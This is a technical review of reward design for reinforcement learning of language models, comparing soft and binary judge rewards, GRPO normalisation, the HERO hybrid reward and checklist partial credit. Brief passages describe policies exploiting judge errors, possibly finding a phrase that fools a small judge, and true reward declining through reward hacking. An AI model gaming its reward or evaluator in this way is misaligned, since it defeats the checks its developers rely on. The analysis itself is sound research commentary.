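With mean-centring, the two rewards give the same update on average. Write gᵢ for the log-probability gradient of rollout i and ḡ for the group's average gradient. The update from sampled verdicts is

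(1/G) Σ (bᵢ − b̄) gᵢ = (1/G) Σ bᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)

Averaging over the judge's random draws replaces each bᵢ with qᵢ, and the result is the soft update. The draws only add noise, with a total variance of

(1/G²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) · ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

This is zero when the judge is certain about every answer and largest when every q is 0.5.

Suppose the judge gives four rollouts probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The centred soft scores are +0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. If the verdicts are sampled from these probabilities, there is a 13% chance that they are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which makes the centred rewards +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The update then favours the third rollout over the second, although the judge gave the second a higher probability. Such reversals average out over many draws.

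Rao-Blackwellization means replacing a random quantity with its conditional mean. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its explicit use in language-model training as just beginning. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that this technique lowers the variance of a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. Averaging m sampled verdicts per answer cuts the added variance to q(1 − q)/m, but using the probability removes all of it with a single call to the judge.

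The amount of noise to remove depends on how often the verifier gives intermediate scores. Su and colleagues published the distilled verifier's scores for 3,000 training samples from MATH. Of these, 73.8% were below 0.1, 17.3% were at least 0.9, and 8.9% lay in between. (Their text gives 9.8% for the middle range, but the rows of their table add up to 8.9%.) If the outer scores are practically 0 and 1, sampling the verdict would contribute about a tenth of the variance of the binary rewards. If they average 0.05 and 0.95, it would contribute about a third. Removing a tenth of the variance would be a modest gain, roughly equivalent to sampling a tenth more rollouts. There is no such breakdown for ExamQA, where intermediate scores may well have been more common.

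### Thresholds and the standard deviation

The two updates are equal only if the verdict is sampled at random. If the judge always outputs its more likely token, the reward is 1 whenever q is above 0.5, so an answer at 0.51 gets the same reward as one at 0.99. Training then raises the share of answers above 0.5 instead of the average q.

Thresholding a verifier's probability at 0.5 helps when the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones but gives both probabilities near 0.5. If right answers get 0.55 and wrong ones 0.45, the thresholded verdict separates them perfectly, while the soft scores differ by only 0.1. But if right answers get 0.3 and wrong ones 0.01, every answer falls below the threshold and gets the same reward, so the signal disappears. Su and colleagues define the verdict as a sample but do not give the sampling temperature. If it was zero, their binary reward was the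 thresholded probability, and their comparison of binary and soft rewards changed the target as well as the noise.

Standard-deviation division breaks the equality even for sampled verdicts. Take two rollouts with probabilities q₁ > q₂. Soft scores always give them advantages of +1 and −1. Sampled verdicts give +1 and −1 if only the first answer passes, the reverse if only the second does, and nothing if they tie. The first rollout's expected advantage is

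q₁(1 − q₂) − q₂(1 − q₁) = q₁ − q₂

Suppose a group contains two responses, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 of being correct. The first response's expected normalised advantage is 0.04 with sampled yes-or-no verdicts and 1 with soft scores. About 94% of the sampled pairs of verdicts tie and yield no update, so on average the sampled verdicts preserve the size of the gap between the probabilities. With soft scores, normalisation gives the same advantage for any nonzero gap.

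The same happens in larger groups. When all four answers in a group were wrong and scored 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, normalising the soft scores gave the highest-scoring answer an advantage of +1.62. If a judge sampled yes-or-no verdicts with those probabilities, that answer's expected advantage would be about +0.11. Under GRPO, a soft score therefore removes sampling noise but also puts far more weight on groups in which the judge's scores differ little.

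### Results on exam questions

The table shows accuracy on the 6,000 test questions. The untrained policy scored 15.0%, and policies rewarded by a rule that looked for the reference answer scored between 22.6% and 26.3%, depending on the algorithm. The last two rows, which appear only in the preprint, use REINFORCE++, a variant that normalises rewards across the whole batch.

| Algorithm | Judge | Binary | Soft | Difference |
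|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% | +3.7 |
| REINFORCE | Distilled 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% | +3.9 |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% | +2.2 |
| RLOO | Distilled 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% | +1.9 |
| GRPO | 72B | 25.5% | 27.0% | +1.5 |
| GRPO | Distilled 7B | 25.0% | 30.3% | +5.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% | −1.5 |
| REINFORCE++ | Distilled 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% | −0.1 |

In the published version, Su and colleagues describe a consistent gain of 2.2 to 5.0 points, but their table shows gains of 1.5 to 5.3. The table also replaces REINFORCE++ with GRPO, which removes the two comparisons in which soft scores did not do better.

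With 6,000 test questions, a gap of up to about 1.6 points could come from the choice of questions alone, if the two policies' errors are independent. The smallest gain and the largest loss are within that margin, but most gains are well outside it.

The RLOO rows come closest to isolating the effect of sampling noise, because RLOO does not divide by the group's standard deviation. They show a gain of about 2 points. The GRPO rows reflect both less noise and a different weighting of groups, with gains of 1.5 points for one judge and 5.3 for the other. The theory does not predict so large a difference between the judges.

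With the distilled verifier, the gain from soft scores shrinks steadily as the binary result improves, from +5.3 when the binary result is 25.0% to −0.1 when it is 29.1%. This would happen if soft scores removed noise that some algorithms already handle well. Chance would also produce this pattern, because an unlucky binary run lowers the binary result and enlarges the apparent gain.

Su and colleagues say that soft scores helped most in the social sciences and humanities, where answers are less clear-cut. Across the six comparisons in the published version, the gain averaged 3.9 points in the humanities, 3.5 in the social sciences and 3.3 in science and engineering. The order fits their explanation, but the differences are small, and humanities questions are only a small part of the test set.

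The RLOO experiment was also repeated with two other starting models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Soft scores led to higher exam results in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.8 points.

### Mathematics and word overlap

The advantage of probabilities over verdicts disappeared in mathematics. Su and colleagues trained the same 7B policy on Chinese school problems whose reference answers average 34 to 54 words. Under GRPO, the policy reached 64.8% accuracy with the distilled verifier's verdicts and 64.0% with its probabilities. With the 72B judge, the figures were 63.9% and 63.3%. Across four algorithms and both judges, probabilities were ahead in one of eight comparisons, and no gap was larger than 0.8 points.

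In the preprint, Su and colleagues suggest that the judge is extremely confident about mathematical answers because it is relatively easy to tell whether they match the reference. This agrees with the variance argument, since a probability q that is almost always near 0 or 1 gives nearly the same reward as the sampled verdict.

Something other than verdict noise probably went wrong in one pair of mathematics runs. DeepSeek-Math-7B, trained with the distilled verifier, scored 23.1% with verdicts as rewards and 40.6% with probabilities, both well below the 49.3% it scored with a simple matching rule.

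The preprint also includes a graded reward that doesn't use a judge, the Jaccard similarity between the policy's answer and the reference. This is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The binary alternative checks whether the answer contains the reference.

| Algorithm | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, word overlap | Exams, binary | Exams, word overlap |
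|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 57.2% | 41.7% | 24.2% | 20.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.5% | 46.2% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| RLOO | 58.5% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 16.6% |

Word overlap did worse in every comparison, by 3.6 to 15.5 points, and one mathematics run ended below the untrained policy's 43.4%. Su and colleagues attribute this to extra words, which lower the score of a correct answer. One ExamQA question has the reference answer "Self-awareness guidance". The correct answer "The activity belongs to self-awareness guidance" shares two of the six distinct words in the two texts, and the wrong answer "self-awareness training" shares one of three, so both score 1/3. The containment rule would accept the first and reject the second. A finer scale doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, and the gains on ExamQA depend on what the judge's probability measures.

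### The evaluator and the number of runs

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct either supplied the rewards or was used to train the model that did. It also graded the test answers, using the same prompt as in training. If a policy had learned to produce wrong answers that this model accepts, the test would have counted them as correct. This bias does not clearly favour either reward, since both rely on the same judge. However, a policy trained on a less noisy reward could learn to exploit the judge's errors faster, just as it could learn to answer correctly faster.

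Su and colleagues compared the evaluator with human graders on 500 test answers. The two agreed on 92.9% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.827 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower in the applied sciences, at 89.1%. The evaluator's overall disagreement rate of 7.1% is higher than the largest gain from soft scores. The evaluator's errors would distort the comparison between the two kinds of policy only if they affected the two unequally. A separate human check of each kind could have shown whether they did.

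On outside benchmarks, Su and colleagues compared a policy trained on soft model scores with one trained on a binary matching rule. The policy trained on soft scores scored 1.0 point higher in mathematics and 2.3 points higher on general benchmarks. The two rewards differ in both scorer and scale, so the result does not isolate the effect of the scale.

Neither version of the paper reports random seeds or error bars, and each setting has one result. A separate experiment in the preprint, on the amount of training data, gives some idea of how much results vary. RLOO with the distilled verifier's binary verdicts reached 30.8% with 20,000 questions and 32.4% with 40,000. The main binary run used the same algorithm and verifier with 30,000 questions and reached 28.1%, which is 3.5 points below the score of about 31.6% that those results would suggest. That gap is larger than three of the six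 gains from soft scores in the published table, including both RLOO gains.

The same experiment produced the highest ExamQA accuracy in either version, 35.0% with 100,000 questions, and according to the preprint it used binary verdicts throughout. The versions also differ on two other datasets, NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct. The preprint reports RLOO accuracies of 39.8% and 44.0% with binary rewards, while the published version reports the same figures for soft rewards, so the evidence that soft scores help outside ExamQA is weaker than the published version suggests.

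### Judges with too little or too much confidence

Su and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge without distillation. The policy's accuracy on ExamQA fell to 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO, but rose to 27.1% under GRPO. Training with GRPO on the 72B judge's soft scores led to nearly the same accuracy, 27.0%.

Su and colleagues attribute the poor results to underconfidence. They say small models may give right answers too low a probability even when their yes-or-no verdicts are accurate. If right answers score 0.05 and wrong ones 0.01, subtracting the mean leaves a very weak signal, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which restores the signal to full strength. This scale invariance could explain why GRPO succeeded with this judge. That is an inference, because Su and colleagues discuss the two failures but not GRPO's success.

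It also leaves much unexplained. A weak signal should have left the policy near its starting accuracy of 15.0%, especially with a KL penalty. Accuracy instead fell to 0.3%, which means that training pushed the policy towards answers that the evaluator rejects. This might happen if the policy found an empty phrase that fools the small judge. According to the preprint, every algorithm also divides rewards by their standard deviation across the batch. If that includes the runs with the untrained judge, the division would have cancelled out a uniform lack of confidence under REINFORCE and RLOO too.

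Another possible explanation is that GRPO limits the effect of outliers. With eight rollouts, no advantage can exceed √7 ≈ 2.65, but a lone high score in a batch of hundreds can be many standard deviations above the mean. A judge that scored nearly everything close to zero and a few odd outputs highly would therefore do far more damage under batch normalisation. GRPO's larger groups may also have helped. Su and colleagues do not report a run with this judge's binary verdicts on ExamQA, which would have been informative.

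Language-model judges tend to be overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge has to answer in a structured data format. At that level, q(1 − q) is below 0.001, so the soft score is effectively a binary verdict. Under GRPO, the small remaining differences could still produce full-sized advantages when every answer in a group receives nearly the same score.

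A judge can be more confident in its incorrect verdicts than in its correct ones. Qi and colleagues tested three Qwen3.5 models as judges and found that a correct verdict had higher token confidence than an incorrect one only 32% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A soft score from such a judge gives its mistakes at least as much weight as its correct verdicts.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a better-calibrated probability trains a better policy. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. They compared two judges that use the same 27-billion-parameter model and don't see a reference answer. One uses ordinary token probabilities. The other has an extra output layer trained for multiple-choice decisions by FuturixAI, the company where both researchers work. They corrected each judge's scores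 with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers, then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 steps. They subtracted the group mean from the scores without dividing by the standard deviation, so the scores kept their scale.

| Reward | Calibration error during training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary token probability | 0.141 | 75.5% |
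| Trained output layer | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Exact answer check (binary) | – | 76.9% |

The calibration error is the average gap between a score and the fraction of answers near that score that are right. The trained output layer halved this error. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points as a result, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +3.1, and each reward had only one training run. One reason for the small effect is that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better verifier had no right answers to separate from wrong ones in those groups.

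The ordinary judge was underconfident here too. Its average score stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, but the policy still improved by 3.3 points without division. Mild underconfidence evidently does not stop a policy from improving under mean-centring, which is another reason to doubt that underconfidence alone caused the collapse to 0.3% in Su and colleagues' RLOO run.

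Good calibration on one set of problems may not carry over to another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the calibration correction to answers of mixed difficulty. When they then trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the company's judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were.

### Coarse and fine verdicts in other work

A sampled rating with more than two levels can also be replaced by its expected value. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked a judge to rate solutions on a 20-level scale and averaged the levels, weighted by the judge's token probabilities. Discrete ratings had tied in 27% of comparisons between solutions to command-line tasks. Widening the scale to 20 levels increased how often the correct solution in a pair scored higher, from 73.1% to 77.5%. In GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on MATH, the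 scores improved sample efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1. Avoiding ties matters less in training than in picking the better of two finished solutions, because a policy in training sees many groups and can learn from those that do not tie.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) comes closest to replicating the ExamQA experiment. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, and had the same judge mark each requirement for an answer as true or false in some runs and on a scale from 0 to 10 in others. The judge writes the graded verdict as a number, so it can be as noisy as a sampled yes or no. The total reward is graded in both cases because it combines several requirements. The design improves on that of Su and colleagues by repeating runs and using a separate, larger model as evaluator.

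Ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is close to an even split, but the result depended on the judge. With the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, and their average advantage across all eight was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they did better in three of eight.

Ratings left a smaller share of answers tied than true-or-false verdicts did in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject area. In seven of the eight, they were also more consistent when the judge assessed the same answer several times. But they were not more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, the judge whose ratings trained better policies, ratings matched the majority judgment of three stronger models less often than verdicts did.

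## Reward-model scores held within bounds set by a rule-based check

A judge's probability and its yes-or-no verdict come from the same model, so they share mistakes. Tao and colleagues' HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) instead combines two scorers with different weaknesses. A rule-based check determines whether an answer's reward is near 0 or near 1, and a reward model then adjusts it slightly. Policies trained with HERO did better than those trained on either scorer alone in nearly every comparison, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the graded scores.

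### What the rule misses and what the reward model lets through

Tao and colleagues compared the two kinds of scorer on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. Three language models answered each problem, and the researchers ran eight verifiers on the 750 answers. Three verifiers were rule-based, two of them from verl, a software framework for reinforcement learning. One was a language model trained to check answers. The other four were the same reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with different cut-offs for accepting an answer. The last column gives Youden's index J, the difference between the two rates.

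| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward (verl) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Rule: math_verify (verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Rule: math_verify (library) | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Language-model verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, cut-off 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, cut-off 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Reward model, cut-off 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
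| Reward model, cut-off 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The best rule has a higher J than the reward model does at any cut-off, even on problems chosen to be difficult for rules, but it rejects nearly a third of the correct answers. The rules fail mostly because of differences in format. In one example, the reference lists ten integers and the model's answer splits the same integers into two sets. The library version rejects this answer, while the verl version accepts it.

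The accuracy figures imply that about 52% of the 750 answers were right. At cut-off 1, 67.7% of the answers the reward model accepted were right, but this precision depends on the share of all answers that are right. If only one answer in ten were right, as may happen on hard training problems, precision would fall to 18% at the same error rates. The best rule accepted no wrong answers in the audit, so its precision would stay at 100%.

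About a quarter of the answers that the best rule rejected were correct. A reward model that ranks these correct answers above the wrong ones could recover some of what the rule misses.

### The reward, step by step

HERO first splits each group by the rule's verdict. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest is at the bottom of a narrow band and the highest at the top. If s is an answer's score, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same verdict, the reward is

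r̂ = −α + 2α · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) if the rule rejects the answer

r̂ = 1 − β + 2β · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) if the rule accepts it

The constants α and β set the half-widths of the bands. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for both when training on easy-to-verify problems, so rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If only one answer has a given verdict, it gets the lowest reward in its band.

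HERO then multiplies all rewards for the prompt by a weight that depends on σ_u, the standard deviation of the reward model's raw scores in the group:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ_u − σ̄)))

Here σ̄ is a running average of σ_u over prompts, and k sets how sharply the weight changes around σ̄. The main text gives a weight range of 0.5 to 2 with k = 5, while the appendix gives 0.4 to 3 with k = 6.

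This example uses a group of four answers, the main text's settings, and an assumed σ̄ of 2. The raw scores below have a standard deviation of 2.59, so the weight is 1.92.

| Answer | Rule | Raw score | Reward in band | Mean-centred | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 8 | 1.05 | +0.55 | +1.06 |
| B | Accepts | 4 | 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.87 |
| C | Rejects | 6 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.87 |
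| D | Rejects | 1 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −1.06 |

Suppose answer C is right but the rule-based check rejects it because of its unusual format. The reward model scores it above B, but the update still makes it less likely, almost as strongly as under a binary reward, where it would get −0.5 before weighting. HERO therefore does little to correct a false negative when the group also contains accepted answers. The same bound prevents a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly from outscoring an accepted one.

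If the rule rejects every answer, the rewards differ only within the band for rejected answers. Suppose the raw scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. The rewards before weighting are −0.05, −0.0375, −0.0125 and 0.05, and the weight is 0.5 because the scores hardly vary. After centring and weighting, the best answer gets +0.03, about 1/34 of what answer A got in the mixed group.

A drawback of the rescaling is that scores spanning 0.08 fill the whole band, just as scores spanning 8 would. If the differences are mostly noise, HERO still ranks the answers by that noise, and the prompt weight reduces the effect but never removes it. On such prompts, the band limits how strongly the policy learns from the reward model, but the direction of learning depends only on the reward model's scores.

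### Dividing by the standard deviation would undo the method

Most of this design would have no effect under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The division cancels any factor shared by a whole group, so the prompt weight would disappear. It would also stretch the narrow band of scores in an all-rejected group to the same scale as other groups, so the best of the four wrong answers above would get an advantage of +1.62 instead of +0.03.

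The paper describes its algorithm as GRPO and lists the training settings without mentioning a change to the advantages. A reader pointed out on the Hugging Face discussion page for Tao and colleagues' paper that the weight should cancel, and a co-author replied that they had removed the advantage normalisation and forgotten to say so. HERO as trained therefore uses group comparison without the division, and anyone who adds its reward to a standard GRPO implementation will be using a different method.

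The reply doesn't say whether the comparison runs also left out the division. If only HERO did, part of its advantage could come from that change, though the change could also have hurt it. By the noise argument of Li and colleagues, the division should help with HERO's reliable gap between verdicts but do harm with the small, noisy differences within a band. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division. It treats a prompt's reward variance as an estimate of how sharply the gradient changes there, so dividing allows larger steps where the gradient changes slowly. It proves faster convergence under certain assumptions. HERO's weight has the opposite effect, giving more influence to prompts with widely spread scores.

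### Results with two base models

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Each training set had 2,000 problems, which were all easy to verify, all hard to verify, or half of each. The easy-to-verify tests are four mathematics benchmarks that a rule can mark. A language model marks the hard-to-verify tests, which are HardVerify-Math, which contains the 250 problems from the audit, and a set of about 750 textbook questions. The table gives average accuracy.

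| Base model | Training problems | Tests | Reward model | Rule | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | Easy | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | Hard | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | Easy | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | Hard | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | Easy | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | Hard | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
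| OctoThinker-8B | Easy | Easy | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Easy | Hard | 28.7% | 30.3% | 32.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard | Easy | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.0% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard | Hard | 30.9% | 27.8% | 34.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mixed | Easy | 35.6% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mixed | Hard | 30.1% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

HERO has the highest average in all 12 rows. On individual benchmarks it beat both alternatives in 34 of 36 cases, and both exceptions were on HardVerify-Math. That consistency is stronger evidence than any single gap, because the paper reports no repeated training runs. Its training curves for the rule and for HERO begin at 69.2% and 72.8% on MATH-500, although both policies should start from the same fine-tuned model. A single evaluation can evidently be off by a few points. (The easy-test averages are steadier, since they combine eight evaluations.)

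Two entries for the reward model are suspect. With Qwen3-4B, the runs on hard and mixed problems have identical scores on all four easy benchmarks but different scores on the hard tests. One set of these easy scores was probably copied by mistake, which leaves HERO's lead on the easy tests uncertain for one of the two training sets. The main table also lists 79.6% on MATH-500 for training on the reward model alone with hard-to-verify problems, but in the appendix the same combination drives accuracy to almost zero by step 150. The 79.6% presumably comes from an earlier point in training or from another run.

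Training Qwen3-4B on hard-to-verify problems with the rule as the only reward left it at 47.4% on the easy tests, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues explain that the rule seldom accepts an answer to these problems, so many groups have zero variance. Their choice of problems may have contributed. They generated solutions to 40,000 problems and called a problem hard to verify if the rule rejected the generated answer. A rejection can also mean that the answer was wrong, so the set probably includes problems that are simply difficult as well as problems whose answers have awkward formats.

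It is also somewhat unclear which rule supplied the training verdicts. The results table lists the verl version, which accepted 68.4% of correct answers in the audit, but the appendix lists the library version, which accepted 38.6%. The difference matters because a weaker rule leaves more room for the reward model to help.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a yes-or-no verifier, the same Qwen3-4B policy reached 62.5% accuracy on the hard tests after training on easy problems, 54.5% after hard ones and 63.3% after mixed ones. HERO scored 3.8, 2.0 and 0.8 points higher than training with this verifier, and 9.2, 2.3 and 5.2 points higher than training with the rule. Much of HERO's gain on hard tests could therefore come from replacing a strict rule with a more flexible scorer, and a binary verifier can provide some of that gain without graded scores.

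### Which parts of the method matter

Each ablation changes one part of HERO, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The "hard-to-verify" column in these results matches HardVerify-Math alone, not the average of the two hard tests. HardVerify-Math has 250 questions. With one answer per question, a gap of up to about 8 points between two policies could be due to chance if their errors are independent.

| Change | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
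|---|---|---|
| Full method, half-width 0.05 | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| No grading within either verdict | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Grading only accepted answers | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Grading only rejected answers | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Half-width 0.1 | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Half-width 0.2 | 59.4% | 68.6% |
| No prompt weights | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 62.8% | 71.4% |
| Weighted sum of rule and score, best of three | 58.7% | 61.4% |

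Removing the grading from both bands lowers performance by 2.6 points on the easy tests and 11.0 on HardVerify-Math, which is the clearest evidence that grading helps. Grading the rejected answers matters more than grading the accepted ones. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of reasoning errors that can be distinguished with a graded penalty. The audit suggests another reason, which is that all the correct answers the rule missed are among the rejected ones, while the rule made few or no mistakes among the accepted ones for grading to correct.

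When training on easy-to-verify problems, wider bands did worse, and a half-width of 0.2 eliminated the gain on the easy tests. When training on mixed problems, a half-width of 0.1 was best, scoring 58.8% on the easy tests, while 0.05 scored 56.4%, almost the same as the rule alone. The main results use the best width for each training set, and the paper does not describe choosing it on separate validation data, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

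Tao and colleagues tried adding the two rewards, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on the rule. On the easy tests, all three versions ended close to the rule alone or below it. If the sum used raw scores, a wrong answer could earn more than a correct one even with 90% of the weight on the rule, because a ten-point lead in score would add 1.0 and outweigh the rule's 0.9. HERO's bands prevent this whatever the scores.

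A reward model ten times larger made little difference. That would make sense if the bands leave only a ranking to learn from and the smaller model already ranks well. In groups with both accepted and rejected answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored the accepted answer higher 79% of the time on average, and 92% of the time in the median group. But these figures only measure agreement with the rule's verdicts, and the ablation suggests that most of the benefit comes from ranking answers that the rule has rejected.

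### Accurate reward models with little spread

HERO gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, on the assumption that they are more useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies spread as a property of the reward model itself. It defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly. Dividing all the model's scores by 1,000 leaves its accuracy unchanged but divides their variance by a million.

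They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the average variance of the scores within a prompt at the start of training. If V falls to a thousandth, this lower limit rises tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the training reward, because small score differences produce a small gradient and keep it from growing quickly. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach more slowly than a very inaccurate one.

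To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on general user requests and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. They multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts to make a scorer that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave scores with little spread. Training with this scorer raised the true reward more slowly than training with learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs, one of these less accurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could decline through reward hacking.

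These runs used RLOO, which does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO does, so the scaled-down scorer's handicap should almost vanish under it. The experiment sampled two answers per prompt, so GRPO's advantages would be +1 and −1 whatever the gap between the two rewards, and the scaled-down scorer would produce practically the same updates as the true reward. Razin and colleagues did not test this with GRPO.

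Three smaller policies were trained with GRPO using four public reward models. The reward model with the most spread in its scores produced the largest rise in training reward for every policy, but never the largest rise in true reward. The larger rise in training reward is weak evidence of faster learning. Training reward has the same units as the spread, so a reward model with wider score differences will show a larger rise even if the policy improves by the same amount.

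*MMR1* (2025), a study of training on images and text, argues that the link between variance and progress carries over to GRPO after "a rescaling of constants". That rescaling is the problem for graded scores, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the part of the variance that comes from scale. The argument is more persuasive for binary rewards, whose variance p(1 − p) depends on the policy's success rate p. If success is so rare that every sampled answer fails, the rewards are all equal, so the division has no differences to enlarge and learning is slow under GRPO too.

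A small spread in scores is still a problem when the scores are noisy. Wang and colleagues show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies their lower limit on the gradient's squared error by 1/V, where V here is the variance of the rewards for a single prompt, so the limit rises as the spread shrinks. GRPO can therefore compensate for a reward model that compresses its scores, but not if the small differences between those scores are mostly noise.

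HERO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows learning is relevant to it. In an all-rejected group with a band half-width of 0.05, the reward variance before weighting is at most 0.0025, a hundredth of the 0.25 that a binary reward has in an evenly split group. The policy therefore learns slowly from the reward model's scores for rejected answers, which limits the damage when those scores are wrong.

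## Checklist scores and partial credit

Some rewards, such as the checklist reward of Dash and colleagues, are graded because the task has several parts and an answer may get only some of them right. In Soft-RLVR, the version of their method with a separate judge, the judge sees a prompt's K checklist questions one at a time and answers each yes or no. The reward is the fraction answered yes.

Partial credit lets a policy learn from prompts it never answers completely, but it also rewards answers that the user would have to reject. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a response that recommends two books but omits both authors earns 0.8 because it meets four of the five requirements.

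### Strict success and its relaxation

Let Yₖ be 1 if a response really meets requirement k and 0 if it does not. Strict success is the product of these values, and partial credit is their average:

S = Y₁ · Y₂ · … · Y_K

S̄ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K) / K

The gap Δ = S̄ − S is zero when a response meets every requirement or none. It is largest, at 1 − 1/K, when a response misses exactly one requirement.

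Dash and colleagues take S as the target and ask whether a checklist reward or a holistic verdict, a single yes or no on the whole response, gives an update closer to the one S would give. All three updates multiply the same log-probability gradient by a number, so the two rewards can be compared by their expected squared difference from S, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose that a holistic verdict accepts a right response with probability a and a wrong one with probability f. On single items, the judge says yes with probability a′ if the response meets the requirement and f′ if it does not. The expected checklist score is then

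f′ + (a′ − f′) · S̄

If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the score is

(1/K²) Σ μₖ(1 − μₖ) ≤ 1/(4K)

where μₖ is the probability of a yes on item k. The bound holds because μ(1 − μ) is never more than 1/4. A holistic verdict can have a variance of 1/4 however many requirements the prompt contains.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for each kind of response. For a right response, the checklist reward is at least as accurate as the holistic verdict if a′ ≥ a. For a wrong response, it is at least as accurate if

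(f′ + (a′ − f′) · Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ f

The left side is the squared bias plus the variance bound. The right side is the squared error of the holistic verdict, which is off by 1 with probability f. Adding items shrinks only the variance, so if the squared bias alone exceeds f, lengthening the checklist cannot bring its squared error below that of the holistic verdict.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, since a judge that misreads a response may get several items wrong at once. With five items and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, averaging would reduce the variance to 60% of a single item's, compared with 20% if the errors were independent.

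### An example with five requirements

Dash and colleagues measured these rates by having GPT-OSS-20B grade the untrained policy's responses and comparing its verdicts with exact rule-based checks. When judging each response as a whole, it accepted 47.7% of correct responses and 33.8% of incorrect ones. When checking individual requirements, it marked as met 87.3% of those the response met and 28.3% of those it missed.

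The table shows the expected squared error of each reward when these rates are applied to a prompt with five requirements and independent errors. The last column, added to their analysis, is for a reward that is 1 only if the judge marks all five items yes.

| Requirements met | Holistic verdict | Fraction passed | All five must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (right) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
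| 3 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
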